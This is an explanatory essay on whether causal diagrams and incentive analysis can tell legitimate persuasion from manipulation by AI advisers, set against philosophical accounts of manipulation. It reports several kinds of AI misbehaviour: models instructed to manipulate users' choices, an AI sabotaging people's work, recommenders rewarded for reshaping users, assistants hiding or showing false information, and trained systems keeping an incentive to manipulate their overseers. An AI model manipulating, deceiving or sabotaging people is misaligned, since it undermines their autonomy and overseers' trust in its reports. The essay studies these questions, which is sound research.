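# Can causal structure separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation?

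## Advisers, principals and causal diagrams

Persuasion and manipulation are ways of changing what another person believes, values or chooses. Most people accept persuasion and object to manipulation, but philosophers disagree about where the boundary is. The question now has practical importance in AI safety research, because AI systems advise very large numbers of people and their developers want them to inform without manipulating. Developers therefore need a definition precise enough to train or test a system against. Some researchers have looked for one in causal models, which are diagrams and equations that show what affects what. Researchers have not settled whether such a definition can be built from causes and incentives alone, or whether it also needs an account of rational agency or consent.

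A patient must choose between surgery and medication, and an AI system has test results that establish which is better for her. The system could show her the lab report and explain it. It could argue for one treatment and answer her objections. It could ask whether she cares more about a quick recovery or avoiding surgery, and leave the conclusion to her. Or it could tell her a frightening story about someone who chose the other option. Any of these might change her mind, and all of them might lead her to the same choice. Many people would object to the frightening story even if it led her to the right treatment, but it is hard to say what that objection is based on.

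The patient in this example is the principal, the person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts, and the AI system is the adviser. "Influence" means any change the adviser causes in the principal's beliefs, values or choices, whether or not the change is acceptable. "Legitimate persuasion" means acceptable forms of informing, arguing and prompting reflection, but what makes them acceptable is disputed. Manipulation has several competing definitions, many of which mention hidden means or a failure to engage the person's reason.

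### Why a ban on influence is no answer

A cautious designer might try to build an adviser that never changes anyone's mind. Such an adviser would be close to useless, and a little decision theory gives the reason. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, measure the value of a piece of information by comparing the utility a person can expect with it and without it, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Write W for the state of the patient's body and U(W, c) for how well treatment c turns out in that state. If the patient learns W before she chooses, she can pick the best treatment in every state, and her expected utility is

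E[max over c of U(W, c)].

If she never learns W, she has to settle on one treatment for all states, and the best she can expect is

max over c of E[U(W, c)].

The information is worth the difference between these two amounts, which is above zero only if the best treatment differs between states. Apart from any reassurance, the patient benefits only if what she hears changes her choice in at least one state.

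Existing AI systems can influence people greatly, for good or harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments showing both. In one, with 2,190 participants, three turns of conversation with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later. In another, with 108 participants, an AI system sabotaged people's work over half an hour and raised their error rate by 40 points. A rule against influence would forbid both. Bengio and colleagues expect that even measures aimed only at manipulation will mean losing some of the educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI, because it is hard to target manipulation alone.

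*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the patient's situation, part of a set of nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the health studies, participants chose between two invented food supplements. Those who picked sleep as their topic read that one product worked quickly but risked grogginess the next morning, while the other was slower and safer. Some participants then talked to the model, which was instructed to favour one product, and others read cards that leaned one way. When told to use specific manipulative techniques, the model reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did, and more often than when it had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate.

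That comparison shows that the instructions mattered, but not how much of the change in any one participant was manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts changes of belief and behaviour, whatever kind of message caused them.

Advisers can also gain from influence without anyone having planned it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that an AI system's training reward often depends on what people do, so a system that can easily change people will often get more reward by doing so. For instance, a recommender system might get more engagement from users whose behaviour it has made easier to predict.

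### The treatment example as a diagram

A causal model predicts how a system behaves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* includes among those predictions what would follow if someone stepped in and changed a part of it. The simplest component of such a model is a graph, which consists of variables and arrows. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, draw an arrow from A to B if A makes a difference to B under some fixed setting of the other variables. The treatment example needs five variables:

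- W, the state of the patient's body, which makes either surgery or medication the better treatment
- M, the adviser's message
- B, the patient's belief about which treatment is better
- C, the treatment she chooses
- U, the utility, which measures how well things turn out for her

The adviser sees W and selects M. The message changes B, the belief fixes C, and W and C together fix U. In arrows, this is

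W → M → B → C → U, with a further arrow W → U.

There is no arrow directly from W to B because the patient can't check the relevant facts about her body herself and learns about them only through the message. She therefore needs an adviser, but relying on one leaves her vulnerable to manipulation.

A causal influence diagram is a graph of this kind with special nodes for an agent's decision and its utility. Here the agent is the adviser, M is the decision node and U is the utility node. The adviser selects its messages to make U as high as it can. The patient is an agent too, but the diagram treats C as an ordinary variable and takes her way of choosing as given. Hammond and colleagues also describe causal games, in which every agent has its own decisions and utilities, but work on influence often uses the simpler diagram. *Agent Incentives* (2021), for example, applies it to a social media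 system that selects posts. The posts change users' opinions, and the opinions affect how many clicks the system collects, so opinion plays the role that belief plays in the treatment example. One can tell from the arrows whether an agent could have an instrumental control incentive over a variable, meaning that its decision changes its expected utility through that variable.

An arrow from M to B shows that the message affects the belief, but not how. The "how" is the job of a structural function, the rule that gives a variable's value from the values of its direct causes. For the patient and her treatment, the rules are

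B = f(M, E), C = g(B), U = h(W, C).

E stands for background facts about the patient, such as how easily a story frightens her. The function g might be "choose the treatment you believe is better", and h gives a higher number when the chosen treatment suits the state of her body. The functions f, g and h always give the same output for the same inputs, so all the uncertainty is in W and E. The adviser selects its policy, the rule for turning W into M, but does not select f, g or h.

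An intervention sets a variable by hand. The notation do(M = s) means that someone forces the message to be "have surgery", whatever the test results were, and leaves the other functions alone. This is different from observing the same message. Suppose the adviser's policy is to recommend surgery exactly when surgery is better, and write W = s for the state in which it is. Then

P(W = s | M = s) = 1, but P(W = s | do(M = s)) = P(W = s).

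An observer can infer from an honest recommendation of surgery that surgery is better. But someone who forces the recommendation learns nothing from it about the patient's body, because the intervention has cut the arrow from W to M. The patient sees the same words in both cases and, unless she knows about the interference, changes her belief in the same way.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose medication was better, but the adviser told a frightening story about it and the patient chose surgery. Would she have chosen surgery if she had seen the lab report? Hammond and colleagues' method first uses what actually happened to infer background facts. If the story only works on people who scare easily, then this patient scares easily. The method holds that fact fixed, sets M by hand to the lab report, and uses the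 model's functions to work out what follows. If people who scare easily can still read a lab report correctly, she would have believed in medication and chosen it. The graph alone could not give this answer, and in general neither could statistics about how patients respond on average, because the question is about this particular patient.

### Graph, functions and labels

The example can be described at three levels, and it is easy to slip from one to another when arguing about manipulation. The graph is the least detailed, recording only which variables affect which, so it supports only coarse conclusions. Everitt and colleagues note that graphical analysis can establish whether an agent has any incentive to respond to changes in a variable, but makes no finer distinction.

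The structural functions specify how, and how strongly, each variable responds to its causes. Two patients can share the same graph even if hearing the story changes one patient's mind completely and the other's hardly at all, or if one believes whatever the lab report supports and the other ignores lab reports.

People also label parts of the model with words such as "reasoning", "fear", "informed" and "pressured". These labels are normative, because whoever applies them is usually also judging whether the influence was acceptable. The function f might turn one message into a belief in medication and another into a belief in surgery, but f does not include the labels "reasoning" and "fear" for those changes, so someone has to add them.

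Akbulut and colleagues measured the use of manipulative cues separately from its effect on people. They picked eight cues, including appeals to fear and appeals to guilt, and had a language model search for them in the conversations about public policy, after checking its judgments against those of human annotators. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it only had a hidden goal. How often the tested model used the cues did not consistently predict how often it changed people's minds, so neither measurement is a good substitute for the other.

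Philosophers of causation have run into a similar gap. Suppose a neighbour promises to water someone's flowers and forgets, and the flowers die. They would have lived if either the neighbour or a passing stranger had watered them. The neighbour and the stranger have the same role in the equations, yet many people would name only the neighbour's neglect as a cause. Pairs of cases with the same equations but different verdicts are called structural isomorphs. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald describes the standard response, adding a normative parameter to the theory of causation, and argues that philosophers with realist sympathies have reason to resist it. The parallel with manipulation is loose, since the question about the flowers is what caused their death, not whether anyone acted wrongly. Still, if even causal verdicts depend on norms, verdicts of manipulation probably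 do too.

### Two rival answers

On one view, some test stated in terms of causes or incentives will separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, starts from a definition of manipulation as intentional, covert influence. On this definition, an agent that does not try to influence a user's preferences is not manipulative, because the intention is missing. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, takes a similar approach. It labels as "delicate" certain parts of the world that an agent should not use as a means to its ends, and proposes a way to train agents not to use them that way. Other such tests compare the principal with how she would have been without the influence, or look at what her choice ultimately depends on.

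This approach is attractive to designers because they set the training objective and can examine it before the system talks to anyone. Nobody has to decide, message by message, whether a sentence appealed to reason or to fear.

The rival view is that no such test is enough by itself, because manipulation is wrong for how it treats a person who can reason and decide. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes rational persuasion to be generally unproblematic because it respects people's autonomy, roughly their capacity as competent rational actors, though it allows for exceptions, such as persuasion that does harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar line between persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person is able to weigh consciously, and manipulation, which often bypasses that scrutiny. A related position relies on consent, that is, on whether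 the principal agreed to the influence or would approve of it.

Accounts of this kind directly explain why the frightening story seems wrong even when it leads to the right treatment, but they are much harder to apply. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) calls the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation important in theory but "hard to sustain in practice", since many conversations contain some of each. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

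Much of the dispute is about what a more detailed diagram could achieve. Reasoning is a causal process, so a defender of causal tests can propose splitting the variable B into two, one for the patient's grasp of the evidence and one for her fear. The lab report and the frightening story would then mostly act along different paths, and a test could permit one path and forbid the other. One objection is that somebody has to choose those variables and decide which of them counts as reasoning. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2010) observes that the choice of variables is partly subjective and can significantly affect the causal conclusions.

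The same problem came up in the online discussion of *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*. A reader suggested defining manipulation as influence that breaks through the boundary between a person and her surroundings, as opposed to influence she lets in. A co-author replied that any information a person receives alters her brain, so it is not trivial to define the boundary so that covert influence bypasses it while other information passes through it. A causal test may be enough if someone can define such a boundary in purely causal terms. But if every workable definition has to rely on a theory of good reasoning or of consent, that theory will justify the distinction, even though the diagram can still express it.

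## Why informing and manipulating have the same causal diagram

An adviser that honestly informs a patient gains by changing her beliefs, just as a manipulative one does. Perhaps the simplest causal test for manipulation, whether the adviser gains anything by changing the principal's beliefs, therefore can't separate the two. It can only identify advisers with nothing to gain, which have no reason to tamper with those beliefs.

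### What counts as an incentive

*Agent Incentives* supplies the formal definition. Suppose the adviser has observed w and follows an optimal policy, meaning one that makes expected utility as high as possible. Let d be another message it could have sent. Write X(d) for the value that a variable X would have taken if the adviser had sent d, and U(X(d)) for the utility that would result if X took that value while the message acted as before on everything else. The adviser has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

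E[U(X(d)) | w] ≠ E[U | w].

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), which *Agent Incentives* builds on, specifies that the inequality must hold for at least one alternative d in at least one situation w that can occur. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the same idea by supposing that the adviser has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. There is an incentive on X if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

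Older work used a broader notion, which covered any variable an agent would want to control, whether or not it could. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. The newer definition requires that the agent can affect the variable. The adviser cannot change W, the state of the patient's body, so it has no instrumental control incentive on W.

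The definition leaves out side effects. If a frightening story leaves the patient afraid of doctors for years, and U counts only how the treatment turns out, the adviser has no incentive on that lasting fear, although the adviser caused it. The inequality also holds whether the influence raises or lowers U. If U also counts the unpleasantness of fear, a storytelling adviser has an incentive on fear in the formal sense, even though it would do better if the story worked without frightening her.

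*Agent Incentives* also proves that a causal influence diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. "Admits" means that at least one model with that graph has the incentive. The path is necessary because changing the decision can't change X if no path leads from the decision to X, and changing X can't change utility if no path leads from X to utility. To show that the path is sufficient, the paper constructs a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are zero. Deciding 1 then gives utility 1, but replacing X with the value it would have had under decision 0 gives utility 0.

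A missing path therefore proves that there is no incentive, whatever the structural functions are, but a path only shows that an incentive is possible. Suppose the adviser's messages can at most move a patient from certain to fairly sure that medication is better, and she would choose surgery only if she thought surgery was better. Every arrow in the graph represents a real effect, but no message changes her choice, so the adviser has no incentive to influence her belief. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one.

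For this reason the theorem is most useful for ruling incentives out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used it this way to analyse a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. No path leads from the action through later states to the reward it earns, so the system has no incentive to set up future rewards for itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so it gives a system an incentive to influence every later state for the sake of future rewards. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained with their method still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

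Having an incentive to manipulate is also different from manipulating. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a system with too little data or training may fail to act on an incentive, and that a system with random settings could, with tiny probability, manipulate people without any incentive.

### A lab report and a frightening story

Suppose surgery is the better treatment for 20% of patients and medication for the other 80%. Without advice, the patient thinks medication is better and takes it. Let U be 1 if she gets the better treatment and 0 if she doesn't, so her expected utility without advice is 0.8. B records only which treatment she thinks is better, not how sure she is, so it has two values.

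In the report model, the adviser shows the patient a lab report that exists only when surgery is better. She reads it, understands what it implies and changes her mind. In the story model, the adviser tells her a frightening story about someone who took medication whenever surgery is better. The story changes her mind regardless of its value as evidence, and would do so even if the adviser told it to every patient. In both models, the adviser stays silent when medication is better.

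| Better treatment (W) | Probability | Message in the report model | Message in the story model | Belief (B) | Choice (C) | Utility (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.2 | Lab report | Frightening story | Surgery | Surgery | 1 |
| Medication | 0.8 | None | None | Medication | Medication | 1 |

Both models have the graph W → M → B → C → U, plus the arrow W → U. The last three columns of the table and the joint distribution of W, B, C and U are also the same in both. Expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 in each.

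The incentive on the patient's belief, B, is also the same whether the adviser's message is a lab report or a story. When surgery is better, the optimal policy is to send the message, which gives utility 1. If her belief had been what it would have been under silence, she would have chosen medication, and utility would have been 0. These utilities differ, so the inequality holds and the adviser has an instrumental control incentive on her belief. Averaged over all patients, holding belief at what it would have been under silence lowers expected utility from 1.0 to 0.8, and this difference of 0.2 is the value of the information to the patient.

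This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because the message reaches U only through B. Giving the patient the belief she would have had under another message therefore has the same effect on utility as sending that message. So the adviser has an incentive to influence her belief whenever some available message would be worse for her than the best one. If that incentive were enough for manipulation, every adviser whose choice of words mattered would be a manipulator. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs.

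The two models differ when medication is better. The storytelling adviser could still tell its story and push the patient into the wrong treatment, while the lab-report adviser has no report to show, so it has no alternative message and no incentive in that situation. A test based on this difference would fail if the lab-report adviser could forge a convincing report but never did, because forging one would only hurt the patient. Its incentives would then match the storyteller's in every situation, but it would still only be informing her.

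Measuring how much information the message carries doesn't distinguish the two cases. Each adviser sends its message only when surgery is better, so anyone who knew the adviser's policy could infer that surgery is better from the story as surely as from the report. But the patient in the story model changes her mind for a different reason. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. By their definition, the storyteller probably manipulates and the adviser with the report doesn't, but none of the quantities above measures how the message changes the patient's mind.

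### An adviser that shares the patient's goal

A system can have an incentive to influence its users' beliefs even when it shares their goals. Worries about influence often start from a mismatch of goals, as with the recommender system that collects clicks, so an obvious remedy is to give the system its users' goals. The treatment example already does this, since U measures how well things turn out for the patient and the adviser gains only what she gains. The adviser still has an incentive to influence her belief, because her belief is its only means of helping her.

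Sharing the patient's goal doesn't make an adviser prefer the report to the story either. Suppose both are available whenever surgery is better. If both always work, each policy is worth 1.0 and the adviser is indifferent. Now suppose the report is hard to follow and convinces only nine patients in ten. Showing it is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, while telling the story is still worth 1.0, so an adviser that maximises the patient's utility will tell the story.

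The patient may well mind being frightened into a decision, even the right one, in which case U is incomplete. With the numbers above, subtracting more than 0.1 from U each time the adviser tells the story would make the report the better policy. But deciding which messages carry the penalty requires the distinction that the test was supposed to provide.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that hiding information from a person can be the best way for an assistant to serve a goal they share. In the paper's model, a person and an AI assistant have the same reward function, though only the person knows it, and each may see only part of the situation. In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but she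 doesn't. If the assistant can only hide items, it serves her best by hiding the versions that won't work.

Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with an unlimited channel for talking to the user never needs to hide anything for this reason, although they warn that talking takes time and that people misunderstand. In the treatment example, the adviser can already talk to the patient. Talking also works by changing the patient's beliefs, so an unlimited channel removes a reason for hiding information but not the incentive to influence those beliefs.

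In another example, a user has to choose between two machines for a computing job. Both have ordinary processors, and she picks her favourite. Later the assistant will have to choose for her between a machine of this kind and one built around graphics processors, and it doesn't know which kind she prefers. Its best response is to make her current choice look like one between the two kinds and see what she picks. It shows her something false so that it can serve her better later. Here too, it wouldn't need to do this if the user and the assistant could communicate freely in both directions.

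People's mistakes can give an assistant a further reason to hold information back. In a third example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing to her, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that she makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value, and they use a standard formula in which the odds of choosing correctly grow exponentially with the difference. After reading the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0 and chooses correctly about 98% of the time. After reading the manual, she is almost always right when the difference is 7, but only about 73% of the time when it is 1. Her expected utility is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant gives her the summary.

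In all three examples, the assistant improves the user's outcome by controlling what she sees. The shared reward function rewards both the summary, which hardly anyone would object to, and the disguised machine, which many people would object to.

### Drawing a finer diagram

A defender of causal tests can fairly reply that the five-variable graph was too coarse to show a real difference between informing and manipulating. There are several ways to add detail to the graph.

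One option is to split B into the patient's grasp of the evidence and her fear. The theorem alone would still treat the two alike, because both would lie on directed paths from the message to utility and the graph would admit an incentive on each. But the structural functions could separate them. If the report doesn't affect her fear, the adviser that uses it has an actual incentive on her grasp of the evidence and none on her fear.

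Allowing more kinds of message can also make the functions more informative, without any new variables inside the patient. When the only messages are "sent" and "not sent", the report model and the story model have the same function from message to belief. If M could also be a clumsy forgery or a frightening story about surgery, the functions might differ. A careful reader would reject the forgery, while a patient who scares easily might respond to either story.

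Another option is to look at what would have happened in cases that didn't occur. Carey uses the example of a lawn and a sprinkler to show that two models can give the same predictions for every experiment but different answers about such cases. The same can happen with advice. Suppose that in one population, 90% of patients believe whatever the adviser recommends and 10% believe the opposite. In another, 80% believe what the adviser recommends, 10% always believe in surgery and 10% always believe in medication. In both populations, 90% believe in surgery if the adviser recommends it, and 10% believe in surgery if the adviser recommends medication. Now take a patient who believed in surgery after the adviser recommended it. If the adviser had recommended medication instead, she would certainly have believed in medication if she came from the first population, but there is a one-in-nine chance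 that she would still have believed in surgery if she came from the second. No experiment on the advice, however large, could show which population she belongs to.

All of these refinements depend on the choice of variables. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that the right nodes for a given training setup may be "ambiguous or counterintuitive", and that the boundaries between a person's preferences, her beliefs and the AI system are hard to draw. A patient's dread of surgery could be a belief that it is dangerous or a strong preference for avoiding pain. The AI system may also represent the world very differently from how we do, so its planning might not look like planning to change anyone's mind, even if that is the result.

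Leaving out a variable can hide an incentive too. If a designer draws an arrow straight from the message to the patient's choice, the diagram has no node for the patient's belief, so it can't show an incentive on that belief. Carey and colleagues make a related point about proxies. Finding no incentive on one variable means little if an incentive on another would lead to the same decisions.

Whether the graph admits an incentive also depends on how much of the system is called the agent. Carey's example is a system that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and the reward is its utility, the future state of the world lies on a path from action to utility, so the graph admits an incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate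 itself, which depends on the present state and the action. No path from action to utility then goes through the future state, so the incentive disappears. In the same way, an adviser that picked the message with the highest predicted benefit for the patient could lose its incentive on her belief while sending her exactly the same messages.

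## Philosophical accounts of manipulation and their use in AI research

An adviser can have the same incentives whether she shows someone a lab report or tells them a frightening story, so a definition that separates the two has to refer to something other than incentives. AI researchers have mostly looked to philosophy for that further criterion. Philosophers have variously suggested that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, tricks her, pressures her, or works without her noticing, or that the manipulator doesn't care whether the message gives her a reason. These accounts classify ordinary cases differently, and the conflicts remain when researchers combine the accounts.

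We can test each account on the same four acts. The first two are the lab report and the frightening story. Suppose the story is true, but the complication it describes is very rare and the patient scares easily. In the third, a different adviser shows a smoker an accurate photograph of a smoker's diseased lungs. He already knew the risks, but the picture upsets him and he quits. In the fourth, an adviser openly flatters the patient, telling her that someone as brave as she is will surely choose surgery. She can see what the adviser is doing, but she enjoys the praise and chooses surgery.

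Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Training or testing an AI system against manipulation requires at least a way to identify it.

### Bypassing reason

If a subliminal message could make people buy a drink without thinking about it at all, most people would call that manipulation. The natural explanation is that the message bypasses reason, meaning that it changes a choice without engaging the person's capacity to weigh reasons. Hardly any other influence does this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging, and points out that none of them completely bypasses deliberation. None of the four acts does either, since even the frightened patient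 is still comparing treatments.

A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. This includes the frightening story, but also the photograph of the lungs, dressing up for a job interview, and asking someone to imagine how an unkind act would feel to its victim. A defender could plausibly answer that some emotional responses are rational, but would then have to explain which appeals to emotion are rational, which the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to do.

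In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that the account also misses cases, because a manipulator can leave the victim's rational capacities intact. He takes these to include revising her beliefs logically, judging options by her own values and acting on the result. In one of his cases, a doctor has decided not to give a ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment but doesn't want to upset her. Ninety per cent of patients survive the treatment. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that ten per cent don't, and she turns it down. He has only exploited a bias she already had, without stirring up any emotion that clouds her thinking. A defender of the account can still say that the doctor subverted her reason, because his wording stopped her from pursuing her goal of living as long as possible.

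That reply doesn't help with two of Gorin's other cases. In the first, someone plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months. To win the victim's trust, the liar gives her only sensible advice and sound arguments until then, but has to leave the country before telling the lie. Gorin thinks the advice was manipulative, although it gave the victim good reasons and she responded to them well. One might object that the liar only planned to manipulate her and never did, but in the second case the plan succeeds. A politician who cares only about climate change adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins the election and brings in emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies could also be the right ones, so that her voters had good reasons to support them.

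To state a bypassing account formally, a modeller has to label some route from message to choice as reasoning, and needs a norm of good reasoning to justify the label. No such label would identify the liar or the politician as a manipulator, because their messages affect choices by the same route as honest advice. If they are manipulators, their reasons for choosing those messages make them so.

### Inducing a faulty state of mind

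Noggle's own 1996 account defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Philosophers often call this the trickery account. Iago is a clear example, because he fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless jealousy. The account also separates the photograph from the story in a way many people will find right. The smoker's alarm at the photograph suits the danger he is in, whereas the patient's fear after the story is out of proportion to a very rare complication.

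Philosophers who like this approach disagree about whose norms count. Noggle (1996) used the influencer's own norms, while others use objective ones. Suppose an adviser badly overestimated the risk of the complication and told the story to make the patient as afraid as it thought she ought to be. It wouldn't be manipulating her by its own norms, but it might be by objective ones.

A modeller can represent a fault in belief fairly easily. If the patient's records support a 20% probability that surgery is better and the story leaves her 90% sure of it, her belief is off by 70 percentage points. But suppose the adviser tells the story only when surgery really is better. Her belief is then true, and any fault lies in her fear or in the attention she gives to one rare case. To represent that, a modeller needs a function from the size of a danger to the right amount of fear, which can't be derived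 from medical data. Noggle's version also requires a model of the adviser's aim, because he defines manipulation as an attempt.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes several cases of manipulation without trickery. In one, a terrible cook tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. He isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In another, a school cafeteria manager puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat well, and any flaw in how they choose their lunch is a side effect.

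In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to bring pressure into the account by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. He argues that someone who gives in to manipulative pressure acts against her own better judgment, which is a mistake just as a false belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this claim will convince people. The claim seems right for a parent who gives in to nagging and regrets it. It fits the cook's wife less well, since she may sincerely judge that eating a bad lunch is better than letting her husband hurt himself.

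### Pressure

The cook's threat fits more naturally with accounts that treat manipulation as a kind of pressure, stronger than rational persuasion but weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in their 1986 book on informed consent. In an example quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient isn't convinced he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, so the doctor hasn't coerced him, but refusing would be awkward.

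Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate. Defining all manipulation as pressure would leave out much of what Iago does. It would also leave out the frightening story, because the adviser hasn't made refusing surgery any worse for the patient.

Pressure is probably the easiest of the five accounts to draw as a diagram. The patient has her own utility V, and the adviser makes a further decision D after it sees her choice C, such as whether to keep helping her. The arrows C → D → V represent a penalty that the adviser can impose. If the adviser threatens a penalty of k for refusing surgery, the threat makes refusing worse for her by k, whereas an honest report changes her estimate of how good each treatment is.

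But the diagram doesn't show whether k is a penalty or a missed reward. An adviser that offers extra help to patients who choose surgery creates the same difference between the options as one that withdraws help from patients who refuse. Anyone who wants to call only the withdrawal "pressure" has to decide what help the patient could already expect or had a right to.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so. This definition fits the case of the doctor who quoted the death rate instead of the survival rate. It also explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people can't critically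 examine an influence they haven't noticed.

A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, which is a problem for the account of manipulation as hidden influence. Guilt trips are often just as obvious to the target. Klenk therefore argues in *(Online) manipulation* (2021) that manipulation is sometimes overt and that its definition has to allow for this.

A causal model of hidden influence needs a variable for the target's awareness. The philosopher Alan Strudler suggests that someone manipulates a person if they change her behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. The model can express this condition as a counterfactual about whether the target would have chosen differently if she had known how the influence was meant to work.

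This test needs no norm of good reasoning, so it should appeal to anyone who wants a purely causal criterion, but it gives some odd results. A framing effect that still worked on people who knew about it would pass. A patient who distrusts AI systems might reject even an accurate lab report once she learned that the adviser had picked it to change her mind, in which case the test would class honest informing as manipulation.

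### Indifference to reasons

Klenk thinks philosophers have focused too much on what manipulators intend and too little on what they fail to do. On his account, manipulators don't choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. The cook picks his threat because it will make his wife eat, and the cafeteria manager arranges the food in whatever way changes what pupils take. The account also covers Gorin's politician, who would have argued for different policies if those had been popular. Klenk used to call this attitude carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference" because many manipulators scheme with great care. Marcia Baron defends a related view, on which a manipulator aims to get someone to do something and is reckless about how, though the manipulator may not be aware of the aim.

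The account may well count too much as manipulation. A pharmacist who reads out a drug's side effects only because the law requires it isn't doing so to reveal reasons to the customer, but few people would call the pharmacist a manipulator. Klenk could reply that the pharmacist isn't trying to influence anyone. That reply wouldn't cover someone who dresses up for a job interview. They are trying to influence the interviewer, but they aren't dressing up to give evidence about what they would wear to work every day.

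An AI adviser that always sends the message with the highest expected benefit for the patient shows her the report only when the report works better than the story. By Klenk's standard, the adviser then seems to be manipulating her, even though she sees accurate evidence and understands it.

A modeller could test for indifference by asking whether the adviser would still send the message if it had the same effect but revealed no reason. The answer depends on the adviser's policy, which designers can study and change. But the test still requires defining when a message reveals a reason, which requires a norm of good reasoning.

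### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies the five accounts to the four acts. It uses the looser version of bypassing reason because none of the acts meets the strict version.

| Act | Bypasses reason | Induces a faulty state of mind | Applies pressure | Influences covertly | Shows indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab report | No | No | No | No | Only if the adviser chose it just because it works |
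| Frightening story | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if she doesn't notice that fear is swaying her | Yes, if the adviser chose it just because it works |
| Photograph of lungs | Yes | No | No | No | Only if the adviser chose it just because it works |
| Open flattery | Yes | Probably not | Slightly, if it would feel ungracious to refuse | No | Yes |

No act gets the same answer in every column if the adviser's motives can vary. The trickery and hidden-influence accounts give the most similar answers, but they differ about a patient who knows the story is scaring her and stays scared, because her fear is still out of proportion but the influence is no longer hidden.

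In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, Cohen reviews the difficulties with existing accounts and suspects that no definition will work. Later in the book, he argues that acts are manipulative to the extent that they resemble clear cases, with no sharp boundary. This may be how people use the word, but a developer still has to decide which messages to train a system to avoid. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for regulating some kinds of manipulation.

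### Definitions for AI systems

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, don't choose between the accounts. They join three of them with an "or". A language agent, meaning an AI system that acts only by producing text, manipulates a person if she responds to its message in a way that benefits the agent, and does so for at least one of these reasons:

- the message has bypassed her rational deliberation
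- she has adopted a faulty mental state
- she faces a cost from the agent for not doing what it says

"Benefit" here can mean a better score on the agent's training objective, such as a higher reward. Kenton and colleagues include this condition to separate manipulation that the objective encourages from error. They don't require intent, partly because it is hard to establish what an AI system intends.

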